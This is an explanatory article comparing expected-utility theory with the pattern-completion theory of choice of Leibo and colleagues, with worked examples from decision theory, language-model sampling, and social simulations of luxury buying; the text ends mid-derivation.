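# Decision-making as predictive pattern completion in humans and language models

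## Two ways to explain a choice: by its value or by its likelihood

Predictive pattern completion is a proposed explanation of how people make decisions and how language models produce their answers and actions. In this account, a person facing a choice predicts what someone like them would do in that situation, then does it. In an older, competing account from economics and philosophy, the person compares the options by how good their results would be and chooses the best one.

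Suppose a hungry woman takes an apple from a table that also has a banana on it. We can explain her choice by value: she expected to get more out of the apple than the banana. We can also explain it by likelihood: she is someone who eats apples, and such a person would take the apple in that situation. Both explanations fit what happened, but they differ on what would have led her to take the banana. Under the first, the banana had to become worth more to her, or the apple less. Under the second, a household custom or a year of eating bananas at breakfast could be enough if it made the banana the expected choice, even if neither fruit became any better or worse. A defender of the first explanation can answer that she values keeping to the custom, so the custom did make the banana worth more to her. Much of the dispute is about whether that answer explains her choice or only describes the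 custom in terms of value.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that human choice in general can be explained by its likelihood. They model the mind on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Jeremy Bentham and the other classic utilitarians used the word to mean an amount of pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today usually mean only a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The preferences need not be selfish, so if the woman would rather give the apple to a friend than eat it, giving it away has the higher utility.

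Most acts can turn out in more than one way, so the theory averages. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over its possible outcomes o, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability if she does A:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Suppose the apple has a 70% chance of being crisp, which she rates at 10, and a 30% chance of being mealy, which she rates at 0. She knows what the banana will be like and rates it at 6. The apple's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the banana's is 6, so she should take the apple. If she rates the banana at 8 instead, she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order (crisp apple, banana, mealy apple), but she should take the banana. The distances between the ratings therefore matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Taking the umbrella has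 the higher expected utility under one set of utilities, 5 to 4, but leaving it at home has the higher expected utility under another set that ranks the outcomes identically, 4.4 to 4.

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring such distances with gambles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The woman is offered either the banana or a lottery ticket that yields a crisp apple or a mealy one, and the odds are varied until she has no preference between the banana and the ticket. If that happens at a 60% chance of the crisp apple, the banana's utility is 6 on a scale from 0 (the mealy apple) to 10 (the crisp one). The scale is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision.

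### Describing a choice and producing it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved a theorem about who counts as a maximizer of expected utility. It puts four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles:

- she can compare any two of them;
- if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A;
- if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B;
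- mixing the same third prize, at the same odds, into two gambles does not change which she prefers.

If and only if her preferences meet these conditions, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The theorem concerns the pattern of her preferences, not how she comes to have them. A person's choices can be described *as if* they maximized something without the person, consciously or not, computing the values of the options and choosing by comparing them. For example, a man might take apples before bananas and bananas before plums because his family always did, without ever thinking about it. His choices form a complete and consistent order, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three fruits describe them perfectly, even though he didn't use numbers or compare the fruits to choose.

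The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg object to arguments that use the theorem to draw conclusions about the mind. They point out that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. The same preferences also fit someone who does not maximize expected utility and whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, so we need a reason beyond the preferences to favor one description over the other.

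*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends mentalism, the view that preferences are real states which a theory can get right or wrong, as physics can with electrons. Behaviourism, the opposing view, is that preferences are only a way of redescribing behavior. A mentalist can take a position between the two claims by holding that the woman really does judge the apple better, and that this judgment explains her choice, without holding that she multiplied anything by a probability. Leibo and colleagues reject the arithmetic, and their theory also starts without a ranking of the options.

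The weaker, as-if claim can still be false. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles on which many people make choices that no set of utilities fits. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. First choose between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. Then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people now go for the $2,500. Write both choices out as expected utilities and cancel what the two sides share. The first requires that

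0.34 × U($2,400) > 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0)

and the second requires exactly the reverse. Expected utility is thus a claim with content even as a mere description, and real people sometimes fail it.

The likelihood account needs the same distinction. A friend who has watched the woman for years can predict that she will take the apple, but that prediction describes her behavior, not what goes on in her head. Predictive pattern completion is the stronger claim that her own brain makes a prediction of this kind and that this prediction produces the act.

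### What it means for a network to predict

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the context "so long and thanks for" as an example, with the vocabulary reduced to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. It generates text by sampling, which means drawing one word at random according to these probabilities. It then adds that word to the context, computes new probabilities and repeats the process. If it draws "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77.

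The probabilities come from a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network receives real text and predicts each word from the words before it. The training program then computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The error is about 0.82 if that word was "all", which had a probability of 0.44, and about 2.53 if it was "that", which had a probability of 0.08. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training therefore minimizes a quantity, but that quantity measures how badly the network predicts text, not whether the text is useful, true or good for anyone.

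Between the network and the drawn word there is one more setting. The network first computes a raw score for each word, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With a score sᵢ for word i and a sampling temperature τ, the formula is:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

A low temperature stretches the differences between scores, so the most probable word wins more often, and a high temperature flattens them. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for the same four words:

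| Next word | Raw score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

If a language model's context describes a hungry woman choosing between an apple and a banana, the possible continuations are her actions. The model might give "takes the apple" a probability of 0.8 and "takes the banana" 0.2. At a sampling temperature of 1, the simulated woman takes the banana one time in five. At a temperature near zero, she almost always takes the apple, and an onlooker would think she firmly prefers apples.

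The onlooker could also treat the logarithm of each act's probability as its utility. If these utilities replace the scores in the softmax formula, a temperature of 1 gives back the original probabilities exactly. Economists use a formula of this shape for people who usually, though not always, take the option they value more. Anything that samples its acts from a prediction can therefore also be described as a slightly erratic maximizer of utility. This description explains little, since the utilities have to change whenever a new context changes the probabilities. But a handful of choices in one setting can't show whether the chooser was acting on value or sampling from a prediction.

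### Where reward comes into a language model

A network trained only to predict text is a base model. It can answer questions to some extent, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. Developers then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In the first, the network still learns to predict words, but from a collection of instructions and suitable responses. In the second, it learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen the better one, and training makes the chosen response more probable. In the third, it is given problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics or logic, and rewarded for reaching that answer.

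That last stage is a case of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and changes so that acts with high rewards become more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the basis of modern reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Reward looks much like utility, so today's assistants are an awkward example for anyone who wants to explain choices without value. But reward acts during training, by changing the weights. Afterwards, the network still computes probabilities from a context, and the program still samples from them. The training method does not settle whether the trained network also estimates the value of its options internally.

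To say how far such training has moved a model, researchers need a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual one is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler). It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under P than under the second distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

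The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the result. In the table, using natural logarithms, the τ = 0.5 column diverges from the τ = 1 column by about 0.08, and the τ = 0.1 column diverges from it by about 0.64. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to this divergence, so that the model does not drift too far from the one they started with.

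### The question

Two findings would count against the idea that prediction alone explains people's choices. One is that the brain calculates what each option is worth, and that disturbing this calculation changes the choice while habits, memories and the situation stay the same. The other is that people reliably choose well when nothing they have learned gives them a pattern to complete. Researchers can test the idea more directly in language models, because they know what the network learned from. If a network that only predicts can never do better than the people it imitates, then something other than prediction must explain why other systems perform above human level, and reward is the obvious candidate.

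The likelihood account must also be falsifiable. If its defenders can add any memory or custom to the context after a choice is made, they can make any choice seem likely, just as defenders of utility can always find something else the chooser must have valued. In a fair test, researchers would fix the context and then obtain the probabilities before anyone chooses.

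## Alice and the apple: the theory of choice by pattern completion

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) introduced the hungry woman with the apple and the banana, whom they call Alice, in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They used her to show how a language model could produce a choice, and their 2026 paper extended the example. The model behind the example specifies what goes into the context of a choice and in what order, so researchers can fix the context before anyone chooses, at least in a simulation.

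### From what Alice sees to what she does

Everything that enters or leaves the model is text. An environment, which works like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game, sends Alice an observation, o, describing what she perceives. She sends back an action, a, and the environment determines what happens next.

Alice has three parts. Her memory, M, is a store of sentences. Her pattern-completion network, p, is a language model whose weights hold the general knowledge she has learned from her culture. Her global workspace, W, is a temporary list of sentences, built anew for each choice, that serves as the network's prompt. The term "global workspace" comes from theories of consciousness in which many brain regions share information through a common workspace.

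In slightly simplified notation, a choice takes five steps:

1. The observation opens the workspace: W₀ = (o).

2. Memory adds sentences. A framing function, φʳ, turns the workspace into a query, and the model retrieves the memory most similar to that query:

   zₖ = argmax S(m, φʳ(Wₖ₋₁)), over all m in M

Here zₖ is the k-th entry added to the workspace, Wₖ₋₁ is the workspace just before zₖ is added, and S measures how similar two pieces of text are. The argmax is the memory m for which S is highest.

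3. The network adds sentences of its own. Another framing function, φᵏ, writes out the workspace followed by a question, such as how Alice is feeling, and the network completes the text:

   zₖ ~ p( · | φᵏ(Wₖ₋₁))

The sign ~ means "sampled from", and the dot stands for any possible continuation. Steps 2 and 3 can come in any order and as often as needed.

4. The network produces the action. After n entries, a framing function φᵃ adds the question of what Alice does next:

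   a ~ p( · | φᵃ(Wₙ))

5. The episode goes into memory. A last framing function, φᵐ, turns the full workspace, now including the action, into a single memory:

   Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {φᵐ(W)}

   Here t counts the choices Alice has made, and ∪ means that the new memory joins the old ones.

In the basic example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. Two retrievals add that she is hungry and that she likes apples. The framing function combines these three sentences with the question of what Alice does next, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. Leibo and colleagues compare this to an actor who plays Alice by predicting what she would do and then doing it.

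None of the five steps contains a utility. The statement that Alice likes apples looks like a preference, but it has no number attached, and the model never weighs it against a similar statement about bananas. The 2024 paper also treats such statements as results of earlier completions. In one of its examples, a person wondering what kind of music they like recalls many occasions of happily listening to Mongolian folk music and few of enjoying electronic dance music. They conclude that they are a folk-music person and put on folk music. These memories already include enjoyment, and the model doesn't explain what made the experiences pleasant, so a defender of utility could look for value there.

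### What would make her take the banana

Suppose Alice's friend Bob asked her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him. This changes only her memory. If step 2 retrieves the request, it enters the prompt, and she will probably eat the banana. If the similarity search misses it, she eats the apple because she has forgotten Bob's request, not because she cares little for him.

A memory that eating apples is forbidden works through the same part of the model as Bob's request, but it matches far more situations, so it affects Alice's behavior whenever apples come up. Leibo and colleagues also expect it to reduce the probability that she eats the apple by more than the request does. Alice's memory contains no ranking of prohibitions above favors, so the larger effect must come from the network's weights, which reflect how people in her culture treat the two.

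If we replace the banana on the table with a plate, Alice does not eat the plate. She needs no memory that plates are inedible, because the weights already make eating one a very improbable continuation. To get her to bite into it, we would have to add an explicit memory that this particular plate is edible.

The questions in step 3 can change the action too. If the first question is how long it is until Alice's next meal, and the answer is that she has a feast in an hour, the likely action is to do nothing. Her appetite, her memories and the fruit are unchanged, but the question has added a fact to the workspace.

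In a simulation, researchers can make any one of these changes by itself and compute the new probabilities. They can't list the contents of a real person's memory, so the theory's predictions about real people are much less precise.

### Two lists of questions

By chaining several questions in step 3, the model can follow a procedure. Leibo and colleagues call such a chain a decision logic and set out two of them. The rationality logic is the procedure of expected utility put into words:

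1. What are my options in this situation?
2. What consequences would follow from each option?
3. Which option has the highest expected value?

The appropriateness logic is the one they think people mostly use:

1. What situation is this?
2. What kind of person am I?
3. What does such a person do here?

They took this second list from James March and Johan Olsen's essay "The Logic of Appropriateness", in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Science*.

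Both lists of questions work the same way. The network answers a question, the answer goes into the workspace, and the next question follows. The "expected value" in the rationality logic is also just the network's answer to a question. No separate component multiplies probabilities by utilities, so Alice can go through all three questions and still get the arithmetic wrong. In an MIT lecture, *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo (2025) counted this shared process as a practical advantage because researchers can give one simulated person the first list and another the second, and compare what they do.

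The theory treats both lists as learned because choosing between them is also a completion. The network can complete "What decision logic should Alice follow?" just as it completes what she does next, and the result depends on what she has seen people do in such situations. An accountant might compare suppliers by listing costs and benefits, because that is how accountants choose suppliers, and an hour later choose clothes for a funeral without comparing anything. Leibo and colleagues also argue that a theory in which calculation is one habit among others is simpler than rational-choice theory. The next section examines this claim.

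Both papers model people *as if* they asked themselves the three questions, without claiming that people literally do so. Yet both also treat people as having something like a language model in their brains, and they match the model's memory to the hippocampus and its network to the neocortex. At MIT, Leibo called the theory a computational model to check against data and added that "we're not saying that the brain works this way". If the theory is only an as-if description, it could fit Alice's choices without explaining them, which is also a weakness of as-if utility functions.

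### How a rule becomes a habit

What Alice learns can end up in her memory or in her network's weights, and Leibo and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of norm. An explicit norm is a rule that people can put into words, such as a law, a proverb or the ban on apples. It affects a choice only when step 2 brings it into the workspace. An implicit norm is a regularity in the weights. For example, people in one culture largely agree on how close to stand during a conversation, but few could state the distance or the exceptions.

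Repetition turns the first kind into the second. If the same sentence keeps entering the workspace, further training on those episodes builds its content into the weights. The content then affects Alice's actions without being retrieved. Leibo and colleagues call this consolidation, the word neuroscientists use for the slow strengthening of memories. Someone who has just learned that Paris is the capital of France may have to recall the book or conversation where they learned it. After enough repetitions, they can answer without recalling the source.

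The 2024 paper describes a way to tell the two states apart in a simulated person by deleting the memory and checking whether the behavior changes. Deleting Alice's memory of the ban on apples before consolidation leaves her free to eat one. If the memory is deleted after consolidation, she still avoids apples but has no record of having learned to.

Implicit norms should therefore be hard to change by argument. A person who feels obliged to give money to the poor of a distant country may reason that richer people give nothing, and the sense of obligation can fade. But according to Leibo and colleagues, such reasoning rarely shifts an implicit norm, which changes through repetition whether the arguments for it are good or bad. They compare this with language models, whose behavior developers can change more reliably by retraining the weights than by adding an instruction to the prompt. They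 don't commit to a training rule for consolidation. They suggest that the network could learn to predict its next observation or the consequence of an action, and leave the choice to later experiments.

### Approval and disapproval as information

In reinforcement learning, a scolding would be a negative reward. For Leibo and colleagues, a scolding is a sentence that enters the context. They use the word sanction for any expression of social approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison term. If c is the context, s a disapproving sanction and a the action it concerns, then

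p(a | c, s) < p(a | c)

The action is less probable with the sanction in the context than without it. Alice also has to learn from her culture which words and gestures express disapproval.

This matters most for bystanders. Suppose you tell a friend that the prime minister acted inappropriately. The prime minister never hears it, so you haven't punished anyone. But your friend now has a slightly different idea of how prime ministers should behave, and may criticize or vote accordingly. Leibo pointed out that someone who becomes president already has an idea of what presidents may do and doesn't need to learn it by trial and error. He also granted that other theories can capture such effects. A reward-based learner that models how others react could also learn from gossip, so the example fits the theory but doesn't rule out its rivals.

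Sanctions also enter the theory's definition of a norm. A convention is a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of precedent, and that would have been different if the precedents had been different. A behavior is normative when a convention of sanctioning, shared widely enough to hold among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. With these definitions, Leibo and colleagues set out to explain five facts about norms:

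- **Context dependence.** Loud speech is fine outdoors and rude in a cinema, and a judge may do things that a litigant may not. In the model, the situation and the person's role are both in the workspace when the network produces the action.
- **Arbitrariness.** A society could have settled on white for funerals instead of black. Precedent can stabilize almost any pattern, useful or not.
- **Automaticity.** People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it, even when distracted. The weights make this a short and very probable completion.
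- **Dynamism.** Norms can hold for decades and then change quickly. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%. Each person who switches adds a precedent for the others.
- **Sanctioning.** People uphold norms by praise, gossip, criticism and punishment.

The theory accounts for the last of these by definition, as its authors acknowledge, because a behavior counts as a norm only if sanctions back it. The first four depend more on the mechanism, but they are broad patterns that the authors chose in advance for the theory to explain, so explaining them supports it less than a correct new prediction would.

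### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists divide thinking into two systems, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Leibo and colleagues use a single network for both. In their theory, a fast judgment is a short chain of completions, and a slow one is a long chain in which each sentence becomes part of the prompt for the next.

Their example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x and the bat costs y, then x + y = 1.10 and y = x + 1, so x = 0.05. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. In the model, "10 cents" is a highly probable direct continuation of the question because it completes the pattern of a simple subtraction. The correct answer becomes likely only if the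 network first writes out the two equations.

People who give the wrong answer often sense that something is off. According to the theory, the network assigns substantial probability both to "10 cents" and to the start of the equations, and the person experiences this split as doubt. Working through the problem is then a learned habit for settling the doubt. The theory also holds that reasoning while memorizing digits is hard because the digits have to keep returning to the workspace, where they interrupt the long chain of reasoning, while a short completion can finish undisturbed.

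If slow thinking is only a longer chain of sentences, it isn't necessarily more accurate, because an early sentence can push all the later ones in the wrong direction. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on politics and arithmetic.

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested 1,111 American adults in spring 2013. They used word problems to measure each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and willingness to use it. The average score was 3.7 out of 9. Each participant then saw a table of results from a fictional study. Some saw a study of a cream for skin rashes, and others saw one of how a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions.

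The tables were designed to mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 90 who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. Of the users, 71% improved, compared with 82% of the non-users, which is evidence for leaving the rash alone. The cream can still seem to work, because more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better.

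Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. The most numerate tenth were right 75% of the time about the skin cream, but only 57% of the time about the handgun ban. Among liberal Democrats, higher numeracy clearly improved performance when the data showed that crime fell after a ban, but hardly at all when the data showed that it rose. The pattern was reversed among conservative Republicans. The gap between the two groups was therefore largest among the most numerate participants.

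Leibo and colleagues wrote out a possible train of thought for a participant who supports gun control. The participant starts from their political identity, notices that many cities with a ban had less crime, then calculates the ratios to be sure. The ratios support the opposite conclusion. The participant suspects a mistake, decides that the two groups of cities were probably not comparable, and returns to the first answer. In the model, the opening sentence about identity makes each later excuse more probable.

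Kahan and colleagues instead expected skilled participants to accept the easy answer when it suited them and to calculate only when it threatened their side. On that view, the supporter of gun control never works out the ratios and so has nothing to explain away. The experiment recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

The finding itself is also in doubt. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment with 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, using the original numbers and five political topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control,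 the political effect was about 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, the opposite of the original pattern, although this difference could have been due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent replication that succeeded, six that failed and three with mixed results.

So identity does seem to affect how people read a table, as we would expect if they were completing the pattern of a person like themselves. The evidence that skill with numbers increases this bias is weak. The theory can explain either result: if skill increases the bias, identity guided the reasoning, and if skill reduces it, the habit of checking ratios was stronger. To test the theory, researchers would have to state beforehand which habit should be stronger in which people.

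### Simulated shoppers

Researchers have run parts of the theory in Concordia, an open-source program for simulating groups of people with language models. In one run that Leibo showed at MIT, a character named Charlie has committed a murder on a train and goes to the lounge car for a drink. Another passenger later tries to question him, but he is too drunk. Researchers can trace each such action to the prompt that led to it, and then to the questions and memories that produced the prompt.

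Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, used Concordia to study why people want luxury goods. They simulated 50 residents of Los Angeles, each running on Google's language model Gemma-3-27B and using the three appropriateness questions. For five simulated days, the agents bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. In the main condition, each agent also went on a first date every day. It read a description of one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two then talked for 80 turns. What it saw and heard went into its memory before the next day's shopping. In the control condition, the agents took part only in the markets.

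The researchers ran each condition ten times. They also ran the same dates with prices held at their starting level, and repeated the comparison with invented brands that could not have been in the language model's training data.

| Condition | Status goods as share of bids | Status goods as share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 12% | 21% |
| Dates | 31% | 35% |
| Dates, fixed prices | 45% | 48% |
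| No dates, invented brands | 19% | 18% |
| Dates, invented brands | 33% | 29% |

Going on dates raised agents' demand for status goods, whether the brands were real or invented. For most goods, demand fell as the price rose. The exception was the Labubu, a collectible doll that became a worldwide craze in 2025, after most of the model's training data was collected. Demand for it rose about 1.45% for each 1% increase in price. In separate simulations, agents who went on dates were also more likely than those who did not to repost political outrage videos (42% vs. 29%) and to choose large public donations (35% vs. 26%).

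Cross and colleagues take the fixed-price result as evidence against the theory that people buy luxuries because the high price proves their wealth. Demand grew even when prices could not rise, so they conclude that the craze caused the rising prices rather than the other way around. That seems right for the price increases. But a Chanel handbag held at its starting price is still expensive, so the control does not show that agents would have wanted it as much if it had been cheap. The agents may also have bought more partly because they could afford more.

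The simulation shows that agents built this way pick up tastes from one another without a programmer giving them a utility for handbags, but it does not establish the whole theory. The network had already been trained on a great deal of text about fashion and status, however, and even an invented name like "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" sounds like a luxury brand. Cross and colleagues compare the results with known patterns in human behavior and leave predicting new ones to future work. The network's weights stayed fixed, so all the learning took place in memory, and the simulation did not test how explicit norms become implicit.

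The 2026 theory paper labels two of its central claims as conjectures. The first is that a population with established norms will tend to keep them, and the second is that newcomers will adopt them. One result from the simulated market is relevant to the first. After the fifth day, Cross and colleagues introduced "influencers" who dismissed mainstream luxury as inauthentic and praised new items. In one run, the agents were soon paying thousands of dollars for a vintage film camera, but the Chanel handbag still sold for $2,000 to $3,900. Older memories in the handbag's favor may have outweighed the new criticism, as the first conjecture would suggest, but the simulation ran for only five more days, which is a short time for a fashion to fade.

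Cross and colleagues did not include agents that used the rationality logic. Such an agent could also have noticed that its dates admired handbags, concluded that a handbag would improve its chances, and bought one. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the appropriateness questions affected what the agents bought.

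## The profit-maximizing manager: is utility maximization a learned script?

Suppose a manager's context contains the sentence "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits", followed by a question about the most effective action. Leibo and colleagues use this case to argue that a pattern-completion network can act like a utility maximizer without being one. The network has learned from texts about business, so it continues with a step that business writers would recommend, such as cutting costs, and the manager takes that step. The goal affects the choice because it is written in the prompt, and the manager needs no inner signal that measures profit.

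Leibo and colleagues also see calculating expected value as a norm that certain professions teach and enforce. An economist who submits a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility may have it rejected, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble at work.

### The argument from simplicity

Their two papers use this idea to argue that prediction should replace utility maximization as a general theory of choice. The argument has four premises:

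1. A predictive network can produce any goal-directed behavior if the goal is in its context, so pattern completion can explain whatever utility maximization explains.
2. Rational-choice theory needs two assumptions: people have a mechanism that maximizes utility, and they have a particular utility function, which the researcher must supply from outside the model.
3. Pattern completion needs only one mechanism, and preferences form inside the model from memories, culture and company.
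4. If two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer the simpler one.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives work. In their account, a bonus changes what managers do because it enters the context, and people in a manager's position tend to respond to bonuses. In the 2024 paper, they also grant that both theories are general enough to account for all the facts. The case for prediction therefore rests on its being simpler.

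### Can prediction reproduce any goal-directed behavior?

The 2024 paper defends the first premise with a general recipe. One writes into the context that the goal of a game is to maximize some quantity r, describes its current state, and asks what the player does. A sufficiently powerful network will continue with the action most likely to maximize r, perhaps after some lines of reasoning.

A network "sufficiently powerful" to always find the best action must somehow work out which action is best, and it might do so by comparing the values of the options internally. A defender of utility could say that the network still contains a maximizer. Leibo and colleagues could accept this and reply that the network learned to maximize, whereas rational-choice theory builds maximization in from the start.

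A weaker network can also make mistakes that a maximizer would not. Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day at $4, and each loaf costs $2 to make, for a profit of $200. At $5 it would sell only 60 loaves and make $180. If most business books recommend raising prices, a manager who completes the usual pattern will raise the price and make $20 less a day. Writing out the sums first would lead the manager to keep the price at $4.

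The theory can explain both managers. Leibo and colleagues attribute a failure to maximize to a weak network, which they compare to gaps in general knowledge, or to a faulty chain of reasoning, which they compare to poor planning. It is hard to think of a choice the theory could not fit. If someone keeps choosing apples after we change every relevant memory, the habit may be in the weights, and we can't edit a person's weights to check.

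Expected utility theory is easier to falsify, because it rules out the choices that many people make in Allais's gambles. That is a strength in a scientific theory, even though those choices are evidence that the theory is false.

### What the researcher has to supply

The second and third premises rely on a count of assumptions, which depends on what we include. An economist who models Alice's choice between two fruits has to supply one number, the difference between their utilities. A researcher who models it by pattern completion has to supply a trained language model, a store of memories and a list of questions. By this count the economist's model is much simpler, since the language model behind the simulated shoppers has about 27 billion weights.

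The 2024 paper replies that any general theory of human behavior needs something like a language model to hold common sense, such as the knowledge that plates are not food. Both sides therefore need one, and only the utility theorist also needs a reward function. This is a fair reply to an equally broad rival theory, but it has less force against an economist who only wants to explain fruit sales and can leave plates out of the model.

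The model also still includes preferences. The same paper assumes that the network's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences" and describes the network as inducing a latent preference ordering over possible actions. The researcher no longer writes the preferences by hand, but they are in the training text.

Using text is still an improvement in one respect, because the people who wrote it knew nothing of the experiment and a researcher can't easily adjust it to get the desired result. Reward functions are easier to adjust, and Leibo and colleagues point out that small changes to the payoffs in a game can change a model's results dramatically. If researchers used one network for every study, they would give up most of their freedom to make such adjustments, though they would still write the memories and choose the questions.

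The corpus also supplies the model with a whole culture. Leibo and colleagues start with adults who already know their culture, and they acknowledge that this approach explains less about how culture began or how children acquire it. An individual's tastes can form within the model, but the surrounding society's tastes come from outside it, much as a utility function does.

Some preferences may not come from culture. The 2024 paper lists the heat of a fire as something that discourages an action, and notes that people can learn about burns from others. But someone had to be burned first, and the theory does not explain why the pain deterred that person.

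### Tastes that change

Leibo and colleagues emphasize changing tastes. Suppose a woman plays rock for part of her life and electronic music later. Economists who infer utilities from choices, and AI researchers who infer reward functions in a similar way, usually assume that the function stays the same, so they have trouble with the obvious explanation that she changed her mind. In the pattern-completion model, new memories and new friends change her answer to "What kind of person am I?", and that changes which music she chooses.

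The direction of causation also differs from that in a standard utility model, where preferences cause behavior. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that people come to like things just because they are familiar, which is one reason advertisers pay for product placement. They also quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way around.

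Rational-choice models can allow for this if utility depends on the past. Suppose the woman's utility for a kind of music is 0.1 times the number of hours she heard it in the previous year. After 50 hours of rock and 20 of electronic music, the utilities are 5 and 2, so she puts on rock. Then she shares a flat with a DJ for a year and hears 30 hours of rock and 90 of electronic music. The same function now gives utilities of 3 and 9, so her taste has changed and she puts on electronic music.

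Leibo and colleagues mention such models, including some in which slow evolution sets the preferences that fast learning uses, and others in which the outcome of one game determines the payoffs of another. They grant that these models succeed within their limits, but suspect they are like epicycles, the extra circles Ptolemy used to make his theory of the planets fit what astronomers saw.

One extra variable for listening hours is a small ad hoc fix, though, and the pattern-completion model stores a much longer record of the past. A case where the two models predict different choices would be more useful. If two women have heard exactly the same music, but only one has come to call herself a rock fan, the formula gives them the same tastes, while the pattern-completion model predicts that the self-described fan is more likely to put on rock. If she does, the economist can add a term for self-description,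 but the original formula will still have made the wrong prediction.

### Why the scripts work

Managers who follow standard advice often make money, and prediction alone doesn't explain why. A network trained on business books full of money-losing advice would complete the profit prompt with that advice, so something other than prediction must have made the standard advice good.

Leibo and colleagues answer that norms are technologies and survive partly because they work. A community may keep a way of reasoning because it produces successful predictions or helps people reach their goals. This happens especially in science, where experiments give feedback from the physical world. Competition between groups and deliberate design can also improve norms. The same could happen in business if badly run firms close and managers copy the survivors. People can then use good methods without knowing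 why they work. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Hadza bow makers.

This reply is plausible, but it depends partly on results, which the manager example left out. Nobody has to calculate an expected utility, and other managers may copy a firm that survived by luck. Still, profit, survival or some other measure of success has shaped the scripts that people complete. Prediction could explain why a manager cuts costs this quarter, while the history of which firms succeeded explains why cutting costs is often a good idea.

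The difference matters when conditions change. If a new tax makes the standard advice unprofitable, a manager who imitates other managers will keep following it until new precedents build up, while one who works out the consequences can abandon it immediately. According to Leibo and colleagues, the second manager is also completing a pattern, the learned procedure of listing options and comparing their results. Here too, success depends on how powerful the network is.

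### When one utility function is enough

Some of the dispute disappears when we write it as mathematics. Let p(a|c) be the probability that a person takes action a in context c, and suppose that it is above zero for every available action. Like the onlooker who treated the logarithms of the simulated woman's probabilities as her utilities, we can set

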